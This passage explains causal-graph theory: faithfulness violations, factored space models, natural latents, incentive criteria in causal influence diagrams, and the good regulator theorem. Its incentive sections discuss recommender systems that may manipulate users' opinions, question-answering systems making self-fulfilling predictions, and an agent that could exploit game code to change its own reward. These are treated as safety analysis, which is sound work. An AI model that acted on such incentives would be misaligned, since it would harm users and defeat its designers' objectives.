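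The proof treats each independence as a polynomial equation in the table entries. If the graph does not entail the independence, some choice of entries violates the equation, so the polynomial is not zero everywhere. The solutions of such an equation have no volume, just as a curve has no area. A finite graph has only finitely many independences, so the exceptions together still have no volume. In the linear example, with coefficients a and b along the path through M and c on the direct arrow, cancellation requires c + ab = 0, which defines a surface in the three-dimensional space of coefficients.

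Boeken and colleagues extend the result well beyond discrete and Gaussian variables. They prove that the faithful distributions form an open and dense set among all distributions that satisfy a given graph. A faithful distribution therefore stays faithful under any small enough change, and every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. They also note that "typical" has more than one meaning, because a set can be negligible in this topological sense and still have positive volume.

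These theorems concern exact independence. A faithful distribution can still have dependences too weak to detect, and Meek already suspected that the interesting problems lay in such near-violations. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) investigates how common near-violations are in linear Gaussian models. It uses partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables after accounting for a conditioning set. A model is λ-strong-faithful if the partial correlation between two variables exceeds λ in absolute value whenever the conditioning set doesn't d-separate them.

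For each setting, they generated 10,000 random graphs, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Among ten-node graphs with an average of two neighbours per node, nearly all failed the test at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01, and about 70% even at 0.001.

These percentages are alarming, but a graph counts as a failure if even one partial correlation is too small. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible conditioning sets, so there are up to 11,520 chances to fail. A single correlation is much less likely to be too small. In the three-variable graph with cancelling paths, with the same uniform coefficients and noise of variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is within 0.01 of zero only about 1.1% of the time. The simulations are therefore a concern mainly for algorithms that reconstruct a graph by testing many independences, and less so for someone asking about one path.

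The failure rate also depends on the shape of the graph. Uhler and colleagues prove that, for ten nodes and λ = 0.01, it is at least 9% for a tree, at least 37% for a single loop (ignoring the direction of the arrows), and over 99.99% when eight parallel two-step routes lead from one variable to another. Making every individual effect strong, by keeping its coefficient well away from zero, helped a great deal in trees, where only one route connects any two variables and nothing can cancel. It made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel routes. These results assume uniformly distributed coefficients, and a distribution with more weight near −1 and 1 would produce fewer near-violations.

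A more basic problem with the defence is that parameters don't always come from a random draw. The thermostat offsets the open window because someone built it to keep the temperature constant. Similarly, a cipher that combines a message with a random key by xor is secure only if the key is exactly uniform, which makes the encrypted text independent of the message. Designers and optimisers can aim for precisely the parameter values that a random draw would miss. The theorems about typical distributions don't cover how often this happens, which is a good reason to be careful about assuming faithfulness in diagrams of agents.

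The rarity of exceptions also doesn't help in a proof about every distribution, because a single exception refutes the conclusion. An author who needs to infer dependence from a path can assume faithfulness explicitly or claim the result only for almost all parameters.

### Variables that determine one another

Some violations persist no matter how the remaining parameters change. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, X is a list of measurements, Y is their mean, and Z is Y plus independent noise. The graph is X → Y → Z, and d-separation correctly shows that X and Z are independent given Y. But Y and Z are also independent given X, because the measurements determine the mean and Z adds no information about it. An arrow joins Y and Z, so no conditioning set can d-separate them.

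Changing the distribution of the measurements or the noise doesn't remove this independence, because Y is the mean by definition. No graph of the three variables has d-separations that exactly match their independences, because these violate the intersection property, which d-separation always satisfies.

This is consistent with Meek's theorem. Among all possible probability tables for Y given X, those that make Y a function of X have zero volume, so determinism is one of the theorem's negligible exceptions. But determinism is normal in a model that contains both details and summaries. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the kinetic energies of its particles, and we would not expect randomly drawn probabilities to produce that relationship.

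The natural-latent conditions conflict with faithfulness. In the mediation diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂, X₂ does not d-separate Λ from X₁, but redundancy requires Λ to be independent of X₁ given X₂. Every exact natural latent is therefore unfaithful to its mediation diagram, and readers who assume faithfulness out of habit rule out exact natural latents.

One remedy is to mark which nodes are functions of their parents and strengthen the d-separation test accordingly. *Causal Networks* (2013), which Verma and Pearl first presented in 1988, describes such an extension, called ID-separation. It works like d-separation, except that a conditioning set also blocks a path if it determines a node on that path. Later work usually calls the strengthened test D-separation, with a capital D. In an example from *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), x and y are connected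 through w, and z does not d-separate them. But if w is a function of z, z D-separates them, because knowing z determines w.

*Bayes-Ball* (2013) finds everything that a set of observed nodes determines by starting with those nodes and repeatedly adding any deterministic node whose parents are all in the set. For instance, if two coins determine whether there is a prize, observing both coins also tells you whether there is one.

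This procedure works only from parents to children. Boeken and colleagues describe a variable D with three children, A, B and C, where B is an exact copy of D. A and C are independent given B, because knowing B means knowing D. D-separation does not detect this independence, because the marked graph records that D determines B but not that B determines D.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that D-separation also fails in the example of the mean. Whether it does depends on whether a path's endpoints can block it. Y is a function of X, so if they can, conditioning on X blocks the path Y → Z. Endpoints can block a path in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026), which builds on D-separation to handle systems of equations. The rule in *Bayes-Ball* likewise makes a determined node irrelevant to every other node. Both definitions detect the independence, so the example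 is a counterexample to ordinary d-separation but not to these two tests.

The problem is harder to avoid in another example. Let A be the pair of results from two independent coin tosses, B the first result and C the second. B and C are independent. They are also independent given A, because A determines both. The graph B ← A → C shows the second independence but not the first. The graph B → A ← C shows the first but not the second, even if A is marked as a deterministic function of B and C. No graph of these three variables shows both.

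### Factored space models

Factored space models replace the graph with a list of independent sources of randomness. The set of possible outcomes is a product, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, with one factor per source, and the model covers every distribution that makes the factors independent. Every variable is a function of the factors. Its history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

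In the last example, the two tosses are the factors. The history of B is {1}, the history of C is {2}, and the history of A is {1, 2}. B and C are therefore structurally independent, whatever the biases of the coins.

Conditioning can connect sources that were independent. If we learn that two tosses match, we can infer the second from the first. The definition therefore also requires that the information not link factors inside a history to factors outside it. Given that the tosses match, the history of the first toss grows to include both. Given the value of A, however, B and C are constants with empty histories, so they are structurally independent given A as well. The same reasoning applies to the example of the mean, since Y is constant once X is known.

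Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are independent given it in every distribution that the model covers. The theorem about d-separation follows as a special case. They convert a Bayesian network into a factored space by giving each node one factor for each combination of its parents' values. The burglar-alarm network needs 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 8 factors, which matches the eight numbers that specify its distribution.

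They also show that if an independence holds throughout some region of the space of distributions, however small, it must be structural. This distinguishes lasting independences from coincidences. In the xor example, the histories of X₁ and Y are {1} and {1, 2}, which overlap, so the model correctly classifies the variables' independence under fair coins as accidental.

Even in a factored space, connected variables can be independent, as in the fair-coin example. Overlapping histories guarantee only that the variables are dependent under some distribution. The theory so far covers only finite spaces, and someone still has to choose the factors. Treating the whole space as one factor is always allowed, but then any two non-constant variables have overlapping histories, so the model can't be used to infer that they are independent.

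### Latent nodes that are only copies

A fork from Λ to X₁ and X₂ looks like a picture of a common cause. Yet any two variables satisfy it if we let Λ be X₁. The diagram requires

P(λ, x₁, x₂) = P(λ) P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

If Λ is a copy of X₁, both sides are zero unless λ = x₁. When λ = x₁, the middle factor on the right is 1, and the equation becomes P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁), which is always true. In the burglar-alarm example, the alarm causes the security company's call and no hidden variable is involved. We can still draw a latent above the alarm and the call and define it as a copy of the alarm, which makes it an exact mediator.

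X₂ works equally well as a mediator, as do the pair (X₁, X₂) and X₁ combined with an unrelated coin toss. With more observables, any set containing all but one of them is a mediator, because conditioning on that set leaves only one variable uncertain. Saying that some latent mediates between the observables therefore gives no information about them, and drawing the latent is not evidence of a common cause.

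Wentworth and Lorell warn that a graph doesn't assert a minimal factorisation. This applies to the mediation diagram too, so a latent can also be irrelevant. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses, the phase of the moon mediates between them. When the observables are dependent, a mediator can't be irrelevant, because its entropy must be at least their mutual information. It can still be a copy of one of them, and the diagram looks the same in every case.

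The redundancy condition excludes most of these trivial choices. For example, the complete record of a first batch of die rolls mediates between that batch and a second one, as the die's bias does, but nobody could reconstruct the record from the second batch.

Wentworth and Lorell also make good use of trivial mediators when they prove what Alice needs to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each one alone. This condition is deterministic redundancy. Alice's latent is also a mediator by assumption, so only a natural latent can provide the guarantee.

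A natural latent is a function of every mediator, including the trivial ones, so no mediator contains less information. Wentworth and Lorell informally call it a minimal latent. Its minimality follows from mediation and redundancy together, and the fork alone does not imply it.

Even a natural latent need not be a common cause. Suppose X₁ is the result of a coin toss and X₂ is the result shown on a screen. The result is an exact natural latent between X₁ and X₂, because it mediates between them and each of them determines it. But this latent is the same variable as X₁, and the toss causes what the screen displays.

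## What a path in an influence diagram shows about incentives

If an accurate diagram of the recommender system has no path from the choice of posts, through the user's opinions, to clicks, the system has no incentive to use those opinions as a means to clicks. If there is such a path, the incentive is only possible, just as an open path in a Bayesian network allows two variables to be dependent but doesn't guarantee it.

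Everitt and colleagues (2021) define four incentives for diagrams with a single decision node D, two concerning information and two concerning influence. Each definition applies to a model, not to the graph alone. An optimal policy maximises expected utility in that model, where utility is the sum of all the utility nodes.

### Value of information and response incentives

A variable has value of information if seeing it before choosing would raise the expected utility the agent can achieve. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed, and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin first raises the player's expected payoff from 1/2 to 1, so the value of information is 1/2. The variable can't be a descendant of the decision D, because showing it to the agent would create a cycle.

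The graphical criterion for value of information has three steps.

1. Draw an information link from X to D if there isn't one already.
2. Mark D and everything the agent observes apart from X.
3. Use d-separation to check whether the marked nodes block every path from X to the utility nodes downstream of D. If they do, X has no value of information in any model with this graph.

An observation that the marked nodes cut off in this way is called nonrequisite.

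In one of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, school affects education, and education affects the grade. The predictor sees the applicant's school and gender, and its utility is accuracy. School is requisite, but gender is nonrequisite because it has no connection to grades in this example. Race, which the predictor does not see, has no value of information because the school or the prediction itself blocks every path from race to accuracy.

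A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to X would change the decision D in at least one state of the background noise. The agent doesn't have to observe X directly. To test for a response incentive, one deletes the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which gives a graph called the minimal reduction, and then looks for a directed path from X to D.

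In the university example, gender has an arrow into the prediction, so a predictor could respond to it, but an optimal predictor has no need to. Deleting that arrow leaves no path from gender to the prediction, while the path from race through school remains. A response incentive is therefore possible for race but not for gender. If the university stops showing the predictor the applicant's school, no path leads from race to the prediction, so a response incentive for race becomes impossible. Race could then have value of information, however, because the school no longer blocks the path from race to accuracy.

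### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable X has value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by also choosing how X is determined. The graphical criterion for this is a directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction of the diagram.

Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. Because the estimate adds no information to the step count, they delete its information link to the decision. This removes the only path from the estimate to fitness, so controlling the estimate has no value. Controlling the tracker's firmware could be valuable through a path that reaches fitness via the decision, since a more accurate step count would allow a better recommendation.

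X can have value of control even if the agent's decision cannot affect it, but an instrumental control incentive on X also requires that the decision can affect X. The definition uses a hypothetical utility, U_{X_d}, which is the utility that would result if the agent's actual decision had all its usual effects, except that X took the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation the agent might face and some alternative d for which the expected value of U_{X_d} differs from that of U.

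The criterion is a directed path from D through X to a utility node. No links need deleting, because a path that leaves D can't return to it. In the recommender system, such a path runs from posts through the user's later opinions to clicks, but none runs through the user's original opinions.

### Soundness and completeness, with the quantifiers

The theorem about instrumental control incentives makes two claims.

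- **Soundness:** for every graph and every node X, if no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node, then X has no instrumental control incentive in any model with that graph.
- **Completeness:** for every graph and every node X, if such a path exists, then X has an instrumental control incentive in at least one model with that graph.

The criteria for the other three incentives are sound and complete in the same sense. The paper combines the two claims in the statement that a graph "admits" an incentive if and only if it has the path. Someone who reads "admits" as "has" will mistake completeness for the converse of soundness, which is the false claim that the path guarantees the incentive.

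The proof of completeness constructs a convenient model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero. Utility then equals D, so the only optimal decision is D = 1, and giving X the value it would have had under D = 0 reduces utility to zero. The proof is not evidence that any real system works like this.

Completeness is harder to prove for value of information. When a path is open, the completeness of d-separation guarantees that utility depends on X in some distribution, but seeing X might still not help. Suppose U = D + X, where D and X can each be 0 or 1. Utility depends on X, yet D = 1 is the best choice whatever X is. Everitt and colleagues point out that Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt at a proof had this gap, and they construct models in which the agent does need the information.

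The simplest version of their construction with a collider resembles the xor example. Let S and T be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The agent observes W = S and O = S × T, then chooses D. Its utility is D × T, so it wants D to match T. Neither observation alone gives any information about T, but their product is S × S × T = T, so the agent always gets a utility of 1 by choosing D = W × O. Without W, its expected utility is zero whatever it chooses.

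### Three models of D → M → U

The smallest graph with a path through an intermediate variable is D → M → U. This graph allows an instrumental control incentive on M, but only one of the following three models has one. All variables are 0 or 1, and the agent observes nothing before choosing.

| Model | Instrumental control incentive on M? | Value of control of M |
|---|---|---|
| M = D and U = M | Yes | 0 |
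| M is a fair coin and U = M | No | 1/2 |
| M = D and U = M xor a fair coin | No | 0 |

When both variables copy, the agent chooses D = 1 and gets 1. It would have got 0 if M had taken the value it has under D = 0, so the incentive is present.

When M is a coin toss, the agent would like M to be 1 but can't affect it. Every policy is optimal, and replacing D changes nothing.

The xor model is less obvious because both arrows represent real effects. D determines M, and changing M always changes U. But the agent doesn't know whether M = 1 will help or hurt, so its expected utility is 1/2 whatever it does.

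A short calculation covers all three models. Let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities that M = 1 when D is 0 and 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be the expected utilities when M is 0 and 1. Then

E[U | D = 1] − E[U | D = 0] = (a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀).

There is an instrumental control incentive on M exactly when this product is not zero. The first factor is zero in the coin-toss model, and the second is zero in the xor model. If the xor coin comes up 1 only 49% of the time, the incentive exists, though choosing D = 1 over D = 0 gains the agent only 0.02. It also exists if the coin is fair but the agent sees it before choosing, in which case the agent can always get 1.

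The table also shows that an instrumental control incentive can exist without value of control. When both variables copy, the agent already has full control of M through D, so direct control would add nothing. The Alignment Forum post *Incentives from a causal perspective* calls instrumental control incentives a refinement of value of control. That is right for the graphical criteria, since any path from D through X to U includes a path from X to U, but it doesn't hold in every model.

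### From "possible" to "present"

The wording of incentive claims varies in this literature. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues states its main results in the form "there is an incentive" if and only if the graph passes the test. Under its formal definitions, a graph has an incentive if some distribution produces one. The 2021 paper uses "admits" in its theorems and captions, but when discussing the recommender system it says that the user's later opinions have an instrumental control incentive. It concludes more carefully that the system "may seek to influence that variable".

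Carey states in the thesis that the graphical criteria can rule an incentive out, but otherwise show only that it is compatible with the graph. Carey leaves open how often compatible incentives are actually present, and suggests addressing this with an argument like Meek's proof that almost all distributions are faithful.

Such an argument works for the instrumental control incentive in D → M → U. If we draw a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁ at random from a smooth distribution, the product above is zero with probability zero. But it can't work in general for value of information or response incentives. Suppose the agent observes X, which is 1 or −1, and the utility is 3 + X if D = 1 and 0 if D = 0. X passes both tests, yet D = 1 is better by at least 2 whatever X is. Changing every utility by less than 1 wouldn't change the best decision, so X has neither incentive in a region of models with positive volume,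 and we can't dismiss these exceptions as coincidences.

### Using a variable and affecting it as a side effect

An arrow from a decision D to a variable X shows that the decision may affect X, but not whether the agent has any use for that effect. For example, a delivery robot that takes the shortest route might scuff the floor. If the scuffs don't affect its utility, the graph forks from the route to the scuffs and the delivery, and the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the scuffs, even though the floor's owner may care about them.

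Carey introduces impact incentives for this purpose. There is an impact incentive on X, relative to a baseline policy, if every optimal policy can make X differ from its baseline value by more than some threshold. The graphical criterion is that X and at least one utility node are both descendants of the decision D. The fork meets this criterion, so an impact incentive on the scuffs is possible. The printed definition restricts X to non-descendants of D, which contradicts the theorem and must be a slip, since a decision can affect only its descendants.

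When a path continues from X to a utility node, the graph doesn't show whether the agent uses X to gain utility or changes it only as a side effect. Suppose a recommender system can show a popular video (D = 1) or nothing (D = 0). The video earns 10 clicks, but it also changes the user's opinions (O = D) in a way that loses one click, so U = 10D − O. Showing the video is optimal and earns 9 clicks. If the user's opinions had stayed the same, it would have earned 10. An instrumental control incentive exists whenever these two expected utilities differ, so there is one on opinions here, even though the system would do better without affecting them.

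Two definitions of intent in Carey's thesis handle this example better. Under the first, based on earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues, a system intends to influence X if an inferior policy would do as well as the optimal one were X to take the value that the optimal policy gives it. Under the second, the system intends to influence X if the optimal policy would do as badly as the inferior one without its influence on X. Neither condition holds in the video example, so the system doesn't intend to change opinions. However, Carey proves that both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as instrumental control incentives. The graph alone therefore can't distinguish a system that manipulates opinions to get clicks from one that changes them even though this makes it do worse.

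The distinction matters for redesigning the system. The designers could reward it for the clicks it would get if opinions stayed unchanged, as estimated by a separate model. This removes the path through later opinions and the instrumental control incentive, but opinions can still drift as a side effect. The designers could instead penalise any departure from the user's baseline opinions. This limits how much opinions change, but it makes them part of the system's objective, so the system may have an incentive to control them. For example, it might suppress other people's political posts to keep the user's views from changing.

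Variables can also be proxies for one another. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, warn that having no incentive on X means little in practice if an incentive on another variable leads to the same decisions. A system with no incentive to influence a user's opinions might still gain from influencing the user's mood, and in doing so change those opinions just as much.

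### How the definitions changed

The 2019 paper defined only observation incentives and intervention incentives, which correspond to value of information and value of control. Carey and colleagues argued a year later that these definitions include more than what shapes an agent's behaviour. Under the 2019 definitions, a chess program has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation even if it cannot bring that about, and a pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even if the altimeter is beyond repair.

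They therefore proposed response incentives and control incentives, which depend on what the agent can respond to or affect. The 2021 paper kept all four concepts and renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives".

The 2020 definition of a control incentive has explicit quantifiers: for every optimal policy, there exist a situation with positive probability and an alternative decision d that changes the expected utility through X. The 2021 version is ambiguous about whether its condition must hold for some d or for every d. It must be for some d, because d can be the decision the agent actually makes, which leaves X unchanged. If the condition had to hold for every d, no variable could have the incentive. The 2021 version also puts the quantifier over situations before the one over optimal policies. With a single decision, this order makes no difference, because an agent can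 combine optimal choices for different situations into one optimal policy.

The older, broader concepts are still useful. An intervention incentive on something the agent supposedly can't affect indicates what the agent might do if that assumption is wrong. The 2019 paper mentions that the right sequence of button presses can make the game *Super Mario* run arbitrary code. An agent playing the game could in principle use this to change its own reward, and few designers would think to include that path in the diagram.

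### Several decisions

When a diagram has more than one decision, an incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at the others. Carey illustrates this with a two-digit combination lock whose code is 9, 9. There is an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the first decision sets the first digit to 9, but not if it sets it to 8, because then the lock stays shut whatever happens next.

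The thesis therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive, depending on whether it holds under every policy, every optimal policy, some optimal policy or some policy. The incentive on the second digit holds under every optimal policy but not under every policy. Turning the other decisions into chance nodes and applying the single-decision test can rule out all four versions. If the test does not rule them out, it shows only that the weakest version is possible, so the incentive might arise only when the other decisions are poor.

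The value of information depends heavily on what the agent remembers. An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it observes all its earlier decisions and everything it saw when making them. A diagram is soluble if the agent forgets only information that is no longer useful. For example, if a second decision affects only one utility node, the agent can forget an earlier observation that gives no further information about that node.

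Solubility lets us work backwards from the last decision. We can find its best policy without knowing the earlier policies, treat that decision as a chance node, and move on to the one before it. This fails in an insoluble diagram. If two people must choose the same number without seeing each other's choice, the best policy for each depends on the other's, so we can't find either one first.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the single-decision result to all soluble diagrams. As before, completeness means that at least one model has the incentive. To construct such a model, van Merwijk et al. let X be a random bit and build the rest of the model so that a policy is optimal exactly when the decision reproduces that bit. They show that the agent can't do this without observing X.

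Insoluble diagrams are harder to analyze. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) studied a proposed criterion with several conditions that, if all met, prove an observation is useless. They showed that some of these conditions are necessary, since an observation can be useful when they fail, but left the others unresolved. If a diagram fails only one of the unresolved conditions, their result doesn't establish that the observation could be useful in even one model, because the criterion may be too weak to prove the observation useless.

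### What a missing path assumes

If the graph is right, a missing path is much stronger evidence than a path, because soundness applies to every model with that graph. *Understanding Agent Incentives* uses this reasoning to analyse a question-answering system rewarded for correct answers. If the system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. The diagram has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system might have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

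Stuart Armstrong's proposed solution, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer until the system has received its reward. Heads removes the arrow from the world to the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so neither case has a complete path from answer to reward. But if an operator sees the answer on tails before the system receives its reward, the path exists even if the diagram doesn't show it.

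The arrows must also represent causes. In an example from the appendix of Carey's thesis, D is 0 or 1, X copies D, and U = X + D. Since X always equals D, one could also write U = 2D and omit the arrow from X to U. The two diagrams give the same joint distribution under every policy, and some of the older literature on influence diagrams accepts both as causal. But only the diagram with the arrow meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive on X. If X really affects U, a reader of the other diagram will wrongly rule the incentive out. (The appendix also states that X has positive value of control, which is true only if X can take values above 1, since otherwise choosing D = 1 already gives the maximum utility of 2.) The criterion for value of information doesn't require the arrows to be causal.

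Other agents can create routes of influence that the diagram doesn't show. Carey notes that if another player observes an agent's policy and responds strategically, the two policies may influence each other outside the causal graph. A single-agent test could then rule out an incentive that exists.

The result also depends on which part of a system counts as the decision-maker. Carey credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method that trains a function to estimate how much reward each action will bring. If the agent is the whole learner, its action affects the next state of the world, which then affects the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, and its utility is that estimate, then the next state is a side effect. The diagram then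 admits an impact incentive on the next state but no instrumental control incentive. The physical system is the same in both cases, and any harm it does to the next state may be just as closely tailored to its objective.

Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2023) offers one reply, roughly that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Modellers can test this by changing how actions affect the next state. A Q-learner that can retrain will adapt, but a component that maximises a fixed set of estimates will go on choosing as before. The test therefore favours the diagram of the whole learner. Carey regards this approach as promising but incomplete, because the answer still depends on which variables the modeller treats as physical quantities and which as the mechanisms that govern them.

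## Premises that are not drawn: quantifiers, shared variables and optimal agents

A causal influence diagram can't show which part of a system counts as the agent, so the modeller has to specify that in words. Theorems about agents also rest on other premises that aren't drawn, such as those about whether a claim covers every agent or only optimal ones, and whether two diagrams refer to the same variables. Authors usually state these premises in the text, but a reader who remembers only the figure or the title will miss them.

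### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem on natural latents has a figure for its statement. Written out in full for two observables, it reads as follows.

For every joint distribution of X₁, X₂, Λ and Λ′, if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 for some functions f₁ and f₂, then Λ′ is a function of Λ with probability 1.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with a series of diagrams, but for two observables a little algebra is enough. Take any value λ of Λ that has positive probability, and any value v of Λ′. Then

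P(Λ′ = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ)

= P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ)

= P(Λ′ = v | λ)².

The first and last steps use redundancy, and the middle one uses mediation. A number that equals its own square is 0 or 1, so once we know λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible.

The calculation combines premises from separate diagrams. It works only because X₁ and X₂ are the same variables, with the same joint distribution, in every diagram. The figure conveys this by repeating the labels.

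The figure also includes a Λ′ whether or not an informative one exists. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables obey a deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given its value. Two fair coins that agree nine times in ten obey no such constraint except a trivial one, because all four combinations of heads and tails are possible. Their redundant latents are all constants, so the theorem implies only that a constant is a function of Λ.

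These coins are also a counterexample to one converse, that a latent which determines every redundant latent must be a mediator. A constant determines all the coins' redundant latents, but it doesn't mediate between the coins, because they are dependent.

### Any latent the other agent might use

The translatability theorem in the same paper applies this result to Alice and Bob. Suppose that they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that each has a latent that mediates between the two. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. The word "guarantee" contains a quantifier, which belongs on one side of the "if and only if":

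[for every mediator Λ_B, Λ_A is a function of Λ_B] if and only if Λ_A is natural.

If we move the quantifier to the front, the statement becomes false:

for every mediator Λ_B, [Λ_A is a function of Λ_B if and only if Λ_A is natural].

For example, Alice and Bob might both use the complete record of a first batch of die rolls as their latent. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's, because the two are identical. But it isn't natural, because nobody could reconstruct the record from a second batch. The diagram for "Λ_A is a function of Λ_B" looks the same in both versions.

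With the quantifier in the right place, the paper proves both directions. If Alice's latent is natural, then every mediator determines it, by the previous theorem. The other direction relies on Bob's freedom to choose a trivial mediator, X₁ or X₂ itself. If we knew that Bob would never choose either, this proof would fail, and Alice might not need a natural latent.

The agents also have to divide their data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Suppose two cameras each photograph the same two coins, which landed independently. Alice divides the data by camera, so her natural latent is the pair of results, which either photograph shows. Bob divides the data by coin. His two observables are independent, so a constant mediates between them. Both agents agree on every probability and have a natural latent for their own division, but Alice's latent is not a function of Bob's.

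Alice and Bob must agree exactly on the predictions. If Alice expects two coins always to match and Bob expects them to be independent, Alice's latent is the coins' shared result and Bob again needs only a constant as his. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in this premise. They also assume that Bob uses latents to explain all the interaction between the observables. If he explains it with a direct arrow from X₁ to X₂, the theorem doesn't cover any latents he may have.

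"Translatability" also suggests translation in both directions, while the theorem provides only one. Bob's latent may contain information that Alice's lacks. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

The version of the theorem for stochastic redundancy concludes that once we know Λ, Λ′ adds nothing about the observables. It needs one more premise, that the two latents are related only through the observables. The diagram for this premise is Λ ← X → Λ′, where X is the pair of observables.

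To see why, let X₁, X₂ and Λ be three independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Λ′ = Λ xor X₁. Λ mediates, since X₁ and X₂ are independent whatever its value. Λ′ is independent of both observables, so it is trivially redundant in the stochastic sense. But Λ and Λ′ together determine X₁. The extra diagram excludes this case, because Λ and Λ′ determine each other once X₁ is known. The deterministic version doesn't need the diagram, because there Λ′ is a function of X₁ and cannot vary with Λ once the observables are fixed.

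### Every good regulator

The title of a much older paper has caused more misunderstanding of its theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator R and a system S, such as a control tower and the aircraft around an airport, which together produce an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, so that outcomes vary as little as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses R as a function of S.

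The proof has two steps. If in some state s the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome z₂, it isn't optimal, because shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the distribution of Z more uneven and lower its entropy. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state therefore have the same outcome. Choosing among them at random adds only what Conant and Ashby call unnecessary complexity, so the simplest optimal regulators always take the same action in a given state.

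The argument is sound, but a function from S to R needn't be a model in any ordinary sense. If closing a valve produces the same outcome whatever the system does, an optimal regulator can close it every time. The claim also doesn't hold for *every* optimal regulator, as the paper concedes, because some choose at random between equivalent actions. The converse is false because even the worst fixed rule for choosing R from S is a function.

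The paper's figure adds to the confusion by showing a disturbance, such as snow, that affects both the system S and the regulator R, though Conant and Ashby warn that its arrows are "merely suggestive". The proof instead lets the regulator choose a separate distribution over actions for each state of S, as if an arrow ran from S to R. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that these are different problems. The proof changes what the regulator does in one state without changing what it does in the others, which is impossible if the regulator can't tell the states apart. The proof still works if what the regulator sees determines S.

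*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers regulators with only partial information. A regulator that sees X, minimises entropy and avoids unnecessary complexity chooses its action as a function of the posterior P(S | X), so two observations with the same posterior lead to the same action. The post emphasises that this result concerns behaviour and implies nothing about internal structure. A commenter objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything, and asked for a practical system to which the theorem applies. The author replied that the theorem is a toy model of optimal behaviour, of interest for the theory of agents and not for building thermostats. This seems right, but it also means the theorem can't support the broad claims about brains that Conant and Ashby drew from it.

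Low entropy is also a strange definition of "good". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* mentions a thermostat that almost always heats the room to 350°F, which would score very well. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Wentworth's post described a regulator that does nothing and reliably leaves the streets full of garbage. Wentworth replied that one can turn any problem of maximising expected utility into one of minimising entropy. The construction makes utilities negative and generates a Z, for instance from a list of coin flips, that has −U bits of entropy given utility U.

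That reply doesn't work as stated. Suppose one policy gives a utility of −1 or −3 with equal probability, and another always gives −2.5. The first has the higher expected utility, −2. The first policy's Z is a list of either one or three fair coin flips, and its total entropy is 3 bits because the length of the list is also uncertain. The second policy's Z has an entropy of only 2.5 bits, so minimising entropy selects the worse policy. The equivalence holds for the entropy of Z given U, but Conant and Ashby's theorem is about the entropy of Z alone.

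### When a regulator has to remember a posterior

Wentworth's repair uses expected utility and adds a second stage. The regulator sees X and stores something about it, M. Later it sees Y, which determines what kind of decision it faces, and it chooses an action using only M and Y. The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to store what it learns from X until it sees Y.
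- M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- Whenever two values of X give different posteriors for S, some value of Y makes the best decision differ between them.

Then M and the posterior P(S | X) determine each other. The theorem does not specify how the regulator encodes the posterior.

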